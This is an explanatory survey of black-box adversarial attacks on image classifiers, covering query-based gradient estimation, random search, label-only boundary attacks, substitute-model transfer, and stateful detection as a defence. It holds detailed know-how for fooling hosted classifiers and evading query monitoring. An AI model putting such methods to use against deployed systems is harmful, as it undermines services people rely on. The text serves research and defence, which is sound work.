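# Black-box adversarial attacks: querying the victim, transferring from other models, and generating attacks online

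## What a black-box attacker knows, and when it queries

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". The change to an image can be so slight that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. Speech recognisers, text classifiers and malware detectors have the same weakness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which publishes a standard terminology for the field, dates the earliest attacks to 1988 and mentions 2004 work on fooling spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples for neural networks.

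Both groups had white-box access to the network they were attacking, meaning they could read its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and compute its gradients (how much the output would change if each input value changed slightly). A black-box attacker can do neither. At best, it can send inputs to the victim model, the one it wants to fool, and read the outputs. Each such exchange is a query. Customers of commercial services usually have only this kind of access, which is why NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind.

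Queries cost money, take time and leave traces in the victim's logs. Much of the research on black-box attacks is therefore about sending fewer queries, sending them earlier, or avoiding them altogether.

### Budget, goal and success

In this section, x is the original image, c(x) is its correct label, f is the victim, and δ is the perturbation the attacker adds. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish two goals in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. An untargeted attack succeeds when f(x + δ) differs from c(x), so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x + δ) equals a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder because, on a classifier with 1,000 labels, only one label counts as success instead of 999.

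Either way, δ has to stay within a perturbation budget. The budget usually limits how much any single value may change, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Colour values commonly run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16/255, the default in the experiments of Suya and colleagues, lets each value change by up to 16. Some papers limit the overall length of δ instead, or look for the smallest δ that works. The budget is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

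The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the victim errs as intended, so it depends on how those inputs were chosen. Suya and colleagues used 100 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, that every victim classified correctly before the attack, so any later error was due to the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) instead reports the victim's accuracy on randomly sampled pictures that have been altered. Subtracting that accuracy from 100% would count mistakes the victim makes even without the attack as successes.

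### Why tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that moving every pixel by a hair should matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and picks a label according to the total. Suppose the attacker wants to push this score up. It raises each input by ε where the weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every input then contributes ε·|wᵢ|, always in the same direction. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score shifts by

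ε · m · n

If a classifier has 1,000 inputs with a mean absolute weight of 0.02, and an attacker changes each input by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only 0.0006 on average, but together they add 0.6. With a decision threshold of zero, an input that scored −0.4 now scores +0.2 and gets the other label. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score by only about 0.02, because its contributions mostly cancel. For a given mean weight, the same per-input change shifts the score more when there are more inputs, as in larger images.

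Deep networks are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, since their designers choose near-linear components to make training easier. The gradient takes over the role of the weights. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters θ does badly on an input x whose correct label is y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is then a single step:

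x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient component, so each value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of ε = 0.25 made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the digits and a stronger network 89.4%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. Whether linearity fully explains the weakness is less settled, though FGSM works either way. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

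A single step uses the slope at the starting point only, and the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants and the plus sign becomes a minus. Suya and colleagues set α to ε divided by the number of steps, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much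 higher loss.

Both formulas need ∇ₓL, which a black-box attacker lacks. It can estimate the gradient by querying the victim many times with slightly different inputs, or it can compute the gradient on a surrogate, a model it controls and uses in place of the victim, and hope that the resulting adversarial example also fools the victim. An adversarial example made on one model that also fools another is said to transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues already took it as known that models with different designs often misclassify the same adversarial example.

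An attacker who relies on transfer is in a weaker position than one with white-box access. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to withstand attacks, and it kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack but more than 64% against attacks transferred from other models. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks, like known black-box methods in general, are not guaranteed to succeed.

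PGD is an iterative attack, and the attacker has to run the whole optimisation again for each new image. Someone with many images to alter, or little time for each, may prefer to train an attack generator, a network that turns any new input into an adversarial example in a single pass. A universal perturbation, one fixed δ that fools a model when added to most inputs, takes even less computation at run time. Both are forms of amortisation, in which the attacker does most of the computation once, in training, and each later attack needs little.

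### What the attacker knows

"Black-box" covers attackers in very different positions. Suya and colleagues survey attacks from 2014 to 2023 and sort them by four assumptions.

Interactive access means the attacker can query the victim before sending the final adversarial input. A malware author may have no such access, because the detector runs on someone else's machine and nobody reports the result. Another attacker may hold an encrypted copy of the victim on its own hardware and query it without limit. If the attacker has access, the kind of feedback also matters. Some interfaces return only a label, such as "match" or "mismatch" from a face-recognition tool. Others return confidence scores for the few most likely labels or for all of them. NIST and many papers call an attack decision-based if the attacker sees only labels and score-based if it sees scores.

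The other two assumptions concern the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. Quality is how much the data overlap with the victim's training data, in images or in labels, and the overlap can be absent, partial or complete. New images from the same distribution count as complete overlap. Quantity is either enough to train a useful model or not enough.

Pretrained models are hard to place in this scheme. Someone who downloads a public ImageNet classifier to attack another ImageNet classifier may have no images of their own, but still benefits from complete overlap between the two models' training data. Suya and colleagues classify this attacker as having no data, but rate the data quality by what the downloaded model was trained on. NIST classifies access to data distributed like the victim's training data as "gray-box", between white-box and black-box. Many attacks labeled black-box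 therefore assume an attacker who knows quite a lot.

An attacker may have no access to the victim, or access with one of three kinds of feedback. Combining these four cases with three grades of data quality and two of data quantity gives 24 combinations, and the survey found no published attack for 12 of them. Only one attack had been designed specifically for an interface that returns the top few scores, although commercial interfaces commonly return just that. Nobody had studied an attacker with plenty of data that resemble the victim's only in part or not at all, even though that is roughly what anyone can collect from the internet.

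### When the attacker queries

Suya and colleagues call an attack interactive if it queries the victim at any point before submitting the final input. This groups an attacker who sends thousands of queries about the one picture it wants to alter with an attacker who queried the victim last month to train a surrogate and has not contacted it since. The usual division into transfer-based, score-based and decision-based attacks is no clearer about when the attacker queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) still uses this division, and describes transfer-based attacks as training a surrogate to approximate the target, without specifying whether the target's answers are used in that training. NIST comes closer by noting that some attackers train their surrogates by querying the victim while others do not.

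The timing of queries separates the cases better. An attacker sends preparation queries to the victim before working on any particular input, and attack-time queries while working on one. Delivering the finished adversarial example counts as neither.

| Kind of attack | Preparation queries | Attack-time queries | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for each input | Possible | Yes | Estimate the gradient from answers, or try random changes and keep those that help |
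| Queries only in preparation | Yes | None | Train a surrogate on the victim's answers, or adjust a generator with them |
| Never queries | None | None | Build the attack on public or self-trained models |

Mixed methods that start from a surrogate's adversarial example and then refine it with the victim's answers still query for each input.

Attacks in the last two rows of the table need no queries at attack time, but those in the middle row query the victim beforehand. Several of the trained generators in the survey, including AdvGAN (2018), belong in the middle row because their developers first trained them on local models and then fine-tuned them with queries to the victim. Awad and colleagues specify zero queries to the victim "during attack generation", and they made no earlier queries either, because their surrogates were publicly available models or ones they had trained themselves.

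An attacker can prepare only if the victim answers its queries beforehand, which never happens for the malware author in the example above. Preparation can also take many more queries than attacking a single input. NIST reports that recent per-input attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while one method that Suya and colleagues cite for copying a small-image classifier without its training data needs at least 4 million. At 1,000 queries per input, making the copy would save queries only after 4,000 attacked inputs, and only if attacks made on the copy transferred reliably to the victim. Preparation queries can be spread over weeks and over unrelated inputs, which probably makes them harder to recognise as an attack, but the victim's operator still has a record of them.

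A zero-query attack never queries the victim, either in preparation or later. Its evaluation can still give the attacker some feedback from the victim. Suya and colleagues found that an attacker could not use success or loss on the local models to decide when to stop optimising, so a paper that picks the best stopping point by looking at the victim gives its attacker information that a real one would not have. Some papers also use the term "no-box attack", which usually implies that the attacker lacks the victim's training data as well as its outputs, but papers differ on what else they rule out. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) uses "NoBox" as shorthand for non-interactive black-box transfer, which rules out only the queries.

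### Two meanings of "online"

In work on attack generators, "online" tends to mean that the attack is generated as inputs arrive. The attacker trains a network in advance, freezes it, and then uses it to alter each new input. The difficulty is speed, because the altered input has to be ready before the original would have been due.

Mladenovic and colleagues use "online" as computer scientists do, for algorithms that must decide without seeing future inputs. In online selection, the attacker watches n items go by, such as sensor readings on the way to a car's controller, and may attack at most k of them, with k much smaller than n. It must decide on each item immediately, and it cannot return to an item it passed over or one on which the attack failed. The limit k reflects the risk that each additional attack will alert a defence, and the possibility that altering every item would take too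 much computing. The attacker wants the k items on which it is most likely to succeed, and if it cannot see the victim, it has to judge this from a surrogate's loss. Any method, including FGSM or PGD, can alter the chosen items, so results on selection don't show how fast an attacker can produce an adversarial example.

### Five quantities for comparison

Attacks this different need to be compared on the same four quantities. The first two are the number of queries sent to the victim during preparation and the number sent during the attack. Combining them hides the most important distinction. The other two are the computing used in preparation, such as training surrogates or generators, and the time needed to produce one adversarial example afterwards. Clock time on stated hardware is a better measure here than the number of iterations, because Suya and colleagues found that one attack ran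 nearly twice as many iterations as another in the same time.

The remaining quantity is success on unseen victims, models that played no part in building the attack. Unseen victims can still closely resemble the surrogates. Suya and colleagues kept their surrogates and victims strictly apart, but the victims, DenseNet-201 and VGG-19, were larger versions of the surrogates, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. The choice of surrogate also matters. Awad and colleagues averaged over 32 pairings of surrogate and victim in each condition and found that ordinary victims kept 32.88% accuracy when the attack came from ordinary surrogates, and 26.58% when it came from surrogates trained on adversarial examples. All of those models had learned to classify the same kinds of ImageNet photographs. A victim with different labels or private training data is a harder test.

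## Querying for every input: the attack on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service that takes an image and returns a list of labels with confidence scores. In 2017 Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin altered a photograph of skiers so that the service's top label became "dog". They worked only from the service's answers to their queries, without access to the model or its training data and without training a surrogate. They described the method in a preprint, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), and a conference paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018).

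The attack had to estimate the gradient from queries at every PGD step, so the total number of queries depended mostly on how many each estimate took.

### One value at a time

Let f(x) be a number that the attacker computes from the victim's scores, such as the score of the target label. The obvious way to estimate its gradient is to raise a single input value i by a small amount h, query the victim, lower the same value by h, query again, and divide the difference by 2h:

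ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / (2h)

Here eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this formula. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which uses function values but no gradients. The main victim, the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, accepts images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. At two queries per value, estimating one complete gradient takes 536,406 queries.

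ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at each step. It picks 128 values at random, estimates the slope for each with two queries (256 in total), and updates only those values. It also starts with a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, which it enlarges to the size of the image, so it has only 3,072 values to search. For difficult images, it later increases the perturbation's resolution and concentrates on regions where the perturbation has already changed most.

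In an untargeted test on 150 ImageNet pictures, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% within 1,500 steps, or 384,000 queries, which took about 20 minutes per picture. The targeted test was much harder and covered one picture, a bagel that ZOO tried to make the classifier label "grand piano". ZOO first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual refinement of the grid, it had not succeeded after 20,000 steps.

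### Many random directions at once

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once, in random directions. Their method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), an older technique for optimising functions whose gradients are unavailable. The attacker draws a vector u with one random number per input value, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It queries the victim once with x + σu and once with x − σu, where σ is small, and repeats this for n different vectors. The gradient estimate is the average

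ĝ = (1/n) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ / (2σ)

Suppose σ is 0.001 and the target label's score is 0.0102 after adding σu and 0.0100 after subtracting it. Dividing the difference of 0.0002 by 2σ, or 0.002, gives a slope of 0.1 in the direction u, so this pair contributes 0.1·u to the average. If the score falls when σu is added, the pair contributes a vector pointing opposite to u. For small σ, each slope is close to ∇f·u, and the average of (∇f·u)·u over many random directions is close to ∇f because the entries of u are independent, so their cross terms cancel.

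The attacker then takes a PGD step with ĝ in place of the true gradient and repeats the process. With 50 pairs per step, each step requires 100 queries, so 100 steps require 10,000. Estimating a single complete gradient by the single-value method requires more than fifty times as many queries as all 100 steps.

Fifty random directions are very few for an image with 268,203 values. By a rough calculation, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about √(50/268,203), or 0.014, where 1 would be perfect alignment. If f is roughly linear near x and the gradient is spread over the whole image, a sign step along this estimate gains about 1.4% of what a sign step along the true gradient would. Correcting 50 single values perfectly, by the same amount each, would gain only 50/268,203, or 0.02%. The noisy estimate does about seventy times better because it moves every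 value, and a slight tendency to move them the right way adds up over the image, as in the linear example of Goodfellow and colleagues. ZOO's coarse grid makes up for part of the disadvantage of changing single values.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a random target label for each, and a budget of ε = 0.05 on a colour scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255). It succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries. The preprint gives the same success rate but a mean of 24,780 queries, so some pictures probably took far more than the median. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 99.6% with a mean of 4,910 queries.

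Adversarial examples take far more queries to make when they must also work under rotation. For ten ImageNet pictures, versions that usually kept the target label when rotated by up to 30 degrees either way took a mean of 3.78 million queries each, even with the perturbation limit doubled to 0.1.

### When only a few scores come back

Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a short list of labels, whose length varied from image to image, and "dog" was not on the list for the skiers. The attacker could not measure whether a small change had made "dog" more likely, and so could not estimate a slope.

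The solution was to start from the other end. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, which the service already labels "dog", and gradually turns it into the photograph of the skiers without losing the label. It begins with a large budget around the skiers' picture, 0.5 in the ImageNet tests, and clips the dog picture to fit. Then it repeats two operations:

1. It estimates the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and changes the image to raise that score.
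2. It shrinks the budget slightly, which forces the image closer to the skiers.

If a change would push "dog" off the returned list, the attacker tries a smaller one. If even very small changes fail, the attacker widens the budget again and shrinks it more slowly from then on. The attack ends when the image lies within the final budget and "dog" is the top label.

On Inception-v3, with only the top label and its score visible, this method succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 pictures at the same final budget of 0.05, with a median of 49,624 queries. Most of those queries probably went to shrinking the budget. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes at least 450 rounds, which would use at least 45,000 queries at 100 per gradient estimate. When Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker see the top ten scores, the success rate was 95.5%, with a mean of 104,342 queries.

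The attack on Google's service used a perturbation budget of 0.1. The final picture still looked like skiers to a person, but the service returned "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%, followed by "snow" at 84% and "arctic" at 70%. The attack had changed the main subject the service recognised but left the labels for the scenery largely intact. An untargeted attack on a picture of a rifle lowered the highest score among gun-related labels until the original class disappeared from the list.

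These were two successful demonstrations on the service as it stood in 2017. Neither paper reports how many queries they took or how often the method would work on other pictures, so the ImageNet figures are only a guide to how many queries the attack needs. The noise in the ImageNet tests was also very small, with σ equal to a quarter of one step on the 255-step colour scale. A service that accepts ordinary 8-bit image files would round most of it away, so an attacker would presumably need larger noise.

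If the service returns labels but no scores, the attacker needs a substitute for the score. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to 50 copies of the current image, sent them all to the victim, and averaged how highly the target label ranked. The more often the label remains despite the noise, the further inside the target region the image probably is. The average replaces the score in the NES formula, but each evaluation now takes 50 queries, so an estimate from 50 pairs takes 5,000. With one label visible, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures with a median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times the median with one score visible.

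Ilyas and colleagues report that a commercial image classifier cost $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that rate, ignoring any free allowance, the median attack would cost about $28 if the classifier returned all its scores, $119 if it returned one label and its score, and $6,500 if it returned only one label.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also try changes without estimating the gradient and keep those that help. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does this with a genetic algorithm. It ranks a population of six altered copies of the image by how strongly the victim favours the target label. The algorithm keeps the best copy unchanged and replaces each of the others with a "child" that takes each pixel value from one of two high-ranking parents. It then adds some random mutation to the child and clips the changes to the perturbation budget.

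On CIFAR-10, with random targets and a budget of 0.05, GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries, while ZOO needed 2,064,798. On ImageNet, GenAttack needed a median of 11,081 and ZOO 2,611,456, and ZOO succeeded on 18 of the 100 pictures, while GenAttack succeeded on all of them. Part of the gap in queries is probably because ZOO keeps reducing the perturbation after its first success, whereas GenAttack stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example within the budget.

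GenAttack's advantage over NES is much less certain. Alzantot and colleagues give a median of 14,737 queries for the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues, and report that GenAttack used 25% fewer. But Ilyas and colleagues reported 11,550 for their own attack on the same model at the same budget, almost the same as GenAttack's figure.

A search without gradients has a clear advantage against some defences. JPEG compression removes very small changes to an image, which also removes the differences that ZOO measures. When the victim compressed ImageNet pictures before classifying them, ZOO never succeeded, while GenAttack succeeded on 89% with a median of 23,822 queries, although with a larger budget of 0.15.

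Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, found an even simpler search that works very well for untargeted attacks. The version for a limit on each value goes as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Query the victim and compute the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin means the attack has succeeded.
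3. Choose a square at a random position. Within it, set each colour to either ε above or ε below the original, again at random.
4. Query the victim with the new image. Keep the change if the margin fell, and discard it otherwise.
5. Repeat from step 3 with squares that shrink over time, until the margin is negative or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 67 pixels on a side for Inception-v3. The shape matters because most image classifiers begin with convolutional filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image. A filter responds most strongly when all the pixels under it change together. If the attacker may alter 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3, the filter fits entirely inside a 6 × 6 square in 16 positions, inside a 3 × 12 rectangle in 10, and inside a strip two pixels wide in none.

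Tests on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, support this reasoning. The attack took an average of 401 queries when it changed scattered pixels independently, 93 when it changed rectangles with one shift per colour, and 73 when it changed squares. Replacing the initial stripes with uniform random noise raised the average for squares to 91.

With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of ImageNet pictures for Inception-v3 and on practically none for ResNet-50 and VGG-16. It used an average of 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median on VGG-16 was 1, so on most pictures the random stripes fooled the model before the attacker had used any feedback. Later researchers used queries to learn universal perturbations that exploit this kind of general weakness.

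The search also reveals when a model is less robust than gradient attacks suggest. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST classifier to resist perturbations that were limited in how much they could change each pixel. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with a different constraint, limiting the perturbation's overall length to 2.5. The classifier kept 36% accuracy under PGD with 100 random restarts, but a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Under the type of limit used in training, the classifier kept 88.25% accuracy against Square Attack and 88.13% against the best white-box attack.

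Query counts mean little without the attack's goal and the feedback it gets from the victim. The following attacks were all run against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 for all but ZOO. ZOO has no fixed budget, but its average distortion was comparable.

| Attack | Goal | Feedback | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, as run by Alzantot and colleagues | Targeted | All scores | 18% | 2,611,456 |
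| NES | Targeted | All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| GenAttack | Targeted | All scores | 100% | 11,081 |
| NES, starting from the target class | Targeted | Top label and score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| NES with noisy copies | Targeted | Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Square Attack | Untargeted | All scores | 99.7% | 24 |

Most of the difference between Square Attack's 24 queries and NES's 11,550 may come from Square Attack's easier goal, so we can't conclude from these figures that random search is hundreds of times more efficient.

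### Seeing only the label

Label-only attacks have improved greatly since the one that took 2.7 million queries. Most of them exploit the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs the victim labels correctly from those it labels incorrectly. The attacker learns from small random changes only near this boundary, where some of them alter the label and others don't. Farther away, they all produce the same label.

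The Boundary Attack (2018) starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves it in random steps along the decision boundary towards the original, rejecting any step that loses the wrong label. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) notes that this random walk often takes many queries. Alzantot and colleagues report that on an undefended ImageNet model it needs about 72 times as many queries on average as GenAttack, although GenAttack has access to all the model's scores.

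HopSkipJump (2019) replaces most of the random search with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It sends many slightly perturbed copies of a point on the boundary, then averages the perturbations, weighting each by +1 if the returned label is wrong and −1 if it is correct. This average points roughly towards the adversarial side. The method is close to the NES estimate, but uses a single bit in place of each difference in scores.

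Researchers who study these attacks often set a query budget, the maximum number of queries an attack can make per input before it counts as a failure. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new query based on all the earlier answers, to make the most of a small budget. Other researchers fix the number of queries and measure the size of the perturbation that remains at the end.

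Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, LGC, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code and the other reconstructs the image from that code. LGC estimates the boundary's direction from labels, much as HopSkipJump does, but it varies the code instead of the pixels. It then decodes the original and altered codes and adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image, so details that the autoencoder cannot reproduce are kept.

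For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 200 pairs of ImageNet pictures, the average length of the perturbation after a given number of queries was:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 61.9 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 21.6 |
| CGBA | 88.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 77.9 |
| LGC | 65.9 | 41.9 | 24.3 | 12.8 |

LGC uses the search method of CGBA, an earlier attack that looks for the boundary along semicircles. The images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so a length of 12.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps out of 255 per value, and 65.9 to about 43. After 1,000 queries, even the newest method leaves changes that a person would easily notice. NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent attacks cannot apply to a targeted label-only attack like this one.

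Khine and colleagues claim a sixfold reduction in perturbation size over the state of the art, which is correct against CGBA at 10,000 queries, but CGBA was the weakest method in this test. Compared with HopSkipJump, which is seven years older than LGC, the reduction is about 1.7-fold, and at 1,000 queries HopSkipJump was slightly ahead. LGC's advantage is larger in untargeted attacks with few queries. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-50, its average perturbation length was 7.3, compared with 29.0 for HopSkipJump. On a vision transformer, a different type of classifier, CGBA did better than LGC, reaching 1.7 after 10,000 untargeted queries compared with 3.1. Khine and colleagues argue that length is a poor guide to what people notice, and LGC scored slightly better there on two measures of visual similarity.

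LGC also requires more than access to labels. The attacker needs an autoencoder. The tests used one trained on ImageNet, which also worked on pictures of places and faces. If the starting code for a targeted attack does not produce the target label, LGC adjusts the code by gradient descent on a classification loss. It is unclear from the description which classifier is used to compute that loss. If it were the victim, the attacker would need its gradients, which label-only access does not provide.

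### Near-identical queries

All these methods send the victim long series of very similar images. An ordinary customer has little reason to send thousands of versions of one photograph. When NES starts from the original picture with a budget of 0.05, no two of its intermediate images differ by more than 0.1 in any pixel value, and the two queries in a pair differ by far less. Each of Square Attack's early queries matches its best image so far in about 95% of the pixels, and later queries match even more closely.

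In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a defence that exploits this, called stateful detection. An ordinary classifier processes each query in isolation. A stateful detector stores each customer's queries, compares every new one with the earlier ones, and raises an alarm when too many are too similar. The operator can then close the account or refuse to answer. Blacklight, a later system, compares compact fingerprints of the images, which is fast enough for a large service. Researchers have since shown that attackers who adapt to such detectors can make them considerably less effective.

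Honest users also send similar images, such as bursts of photographs or frames from a video, so a detector strict enough to catch every attack would probably block some customers too. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts is harder to catch if the detector keeps a separate history for each account, and one who runs a copy of the model on their own hardware leaves no history. The defence is also of little use when the first query succeeds, as it did for most pictures in Square Attack's test on VGG-16.

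## Substitute models and the attacks on hosted classifiers

Stateful detection looks for long runs of similar queries. An attacker can avoid these by querying the victim beforehand about other inputs and training a surrogate on the answers. The attacker then sends no queries while altering new inputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues did this to classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They call a surrogate trained this way a substitute.

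### Training the substitute

The attacker in this scenario sees only labels and has no large collection of data, so it has to decide which inputs are worth a query. Random noise did not work. Substitutes trained on the victim's labels for noisy inputs failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. Papernot and colleagues instead grew a small set of realistic images:

1. The attacker collects a few images of each class, such as ten of each digit, and chooses a network design that suits the task.
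2. It sends the images to the victim and records the labels.
3. It trains the substitute from scratch on these images and labels.
4. From each image x it makes a new one, x + λ · sign(J(x)). Here J(x) holds the slope of the substitute's output for the victim's label with respect to each pixel. It is one row of the Jacobian, the matrix of all such slopes.
5. It adds the new images to the set and goes back to step 2, querying only the images that have no label yet.

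The formula in step 4 looks like FGSM, but its purpose is to produce images in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly. The victim's labels for these images are the most informative about its decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for pixels between 0 and 1.

Each round doubles the set, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n · 2^ρ queries. With 100 images, six rounds take 6,400 queries and ten take 102,400. To slow this growth, the attacker can stop doubling after σ rounds and extend only κ randomly chosen images in each later round, which takes n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds from the same 100 images take 3,600 queries. The attacker can also reverse the sign of λ from time to time, because the new images otherwise reach the limits of the pixel range. In a test on a local network, the reversals raised the substitute's agreement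 with the victim from 78% to 89%. Adding the query-saving step lowered it to 83%.

### MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For the MetaMind test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to the company's service, which trained a classifier in 36 hours and reported 94.97% accuracy. The service did not disclose the classifier's design or parameters. They then ran the attack with two starting sets, one of 150 digits from MNIST's test set and one of 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

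After six rounds, the two substitutes classified only 81.2% and 67.0% of the test digits correctly. FGSM examples made on them with a budget of 0.3 still fooled MetaMind's classifier on 84.24% and 78.72% of 10,000 digits. The trackpad result, the second in each pair, is more informative because that attacker had no MNIST images while training the substitute.

For Amazon and Google, the attack started from 100 test digits. Papernot and colleagues compared a neural-network substitute with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The victims misclassified the following shares of the altered digits:

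| Preparation queries | Amazon, network | Amazon, logistic | Google, network | Google, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably explains why the logistic substitute did so well after 800 queries. Those 800 queries were enough to attack 10,000 digits, an average of 0.08 per digit.

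The researchers attacked digit classifiers they had created through their own accounts, not products the companies had built for customers. MNIST also makes the attack easy. The images have only 784 values, any wrong label counted as success, and the changes allowed by a budget of 0.3 (77 steps out of 255) are clearly visible. Amazon's and Google's models misclassified about 8% of the unaltered digits, and the success rates include such errors.

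The attack was less successful on traffic signs. With the same budget, it succeeded on 64% to 69% of the pictures against a local classifier of 43 types of German signs. The starting sets contained 500 or 1,000 pictures, so six doublings would take 32,000 or 64,000 queries. The victim was trained on 35,000 pictures.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, argues that copying the victim has an advantage over training on independent data, because the attacker can improve transfer by putting in more effort instead of just hoping for it. The experiments by Papernot and colleagues support this only in part. One traffic-sign substitute was less accurate than the others (60% compared with 71%), but its adversarial examples transferred at least as well. The substitute's design made a larger difference. Against a local MNIST classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.4,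 nine designs had success rates between 43% and 76%, and the best was a copy of the victim's own design. Papernot and colleagues call this influence limited, but an attacker who picked the worst design would lose almost half the successes the best one achieved.

AdvGAN later built this kind of copying into the training of an attack generator.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Papernot and colleagues relied on the fact that inputs altered to fool one network can also fool another, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had discovered three years earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to each MNIST training digit that would make a classifier fail, then tested the altered digits on other classifiers. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units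 in 20.3% of cases. In the opposite direction, the rate was 6.6%. Random noise more than one and a half times as large as the adversarial changes fooled neither network.

These rates are low because a change just big enough to fool one network is often too small to fool another. Fooling a heavily constrained linear classifier required changes more than twice as large, and those changes fooled the two networks in 47% and 48% of cases. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, so they were not specific to one network or one training set.

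Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both models' vulnerability to adversarial examples and the transfer of those examples between models to near-linearity. Two linear classifiers that learn the same task tend to arrive at similar weights, so the same changes to an input fool both. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates this with two classifiers trained on different samples to tell 3s from 7s.

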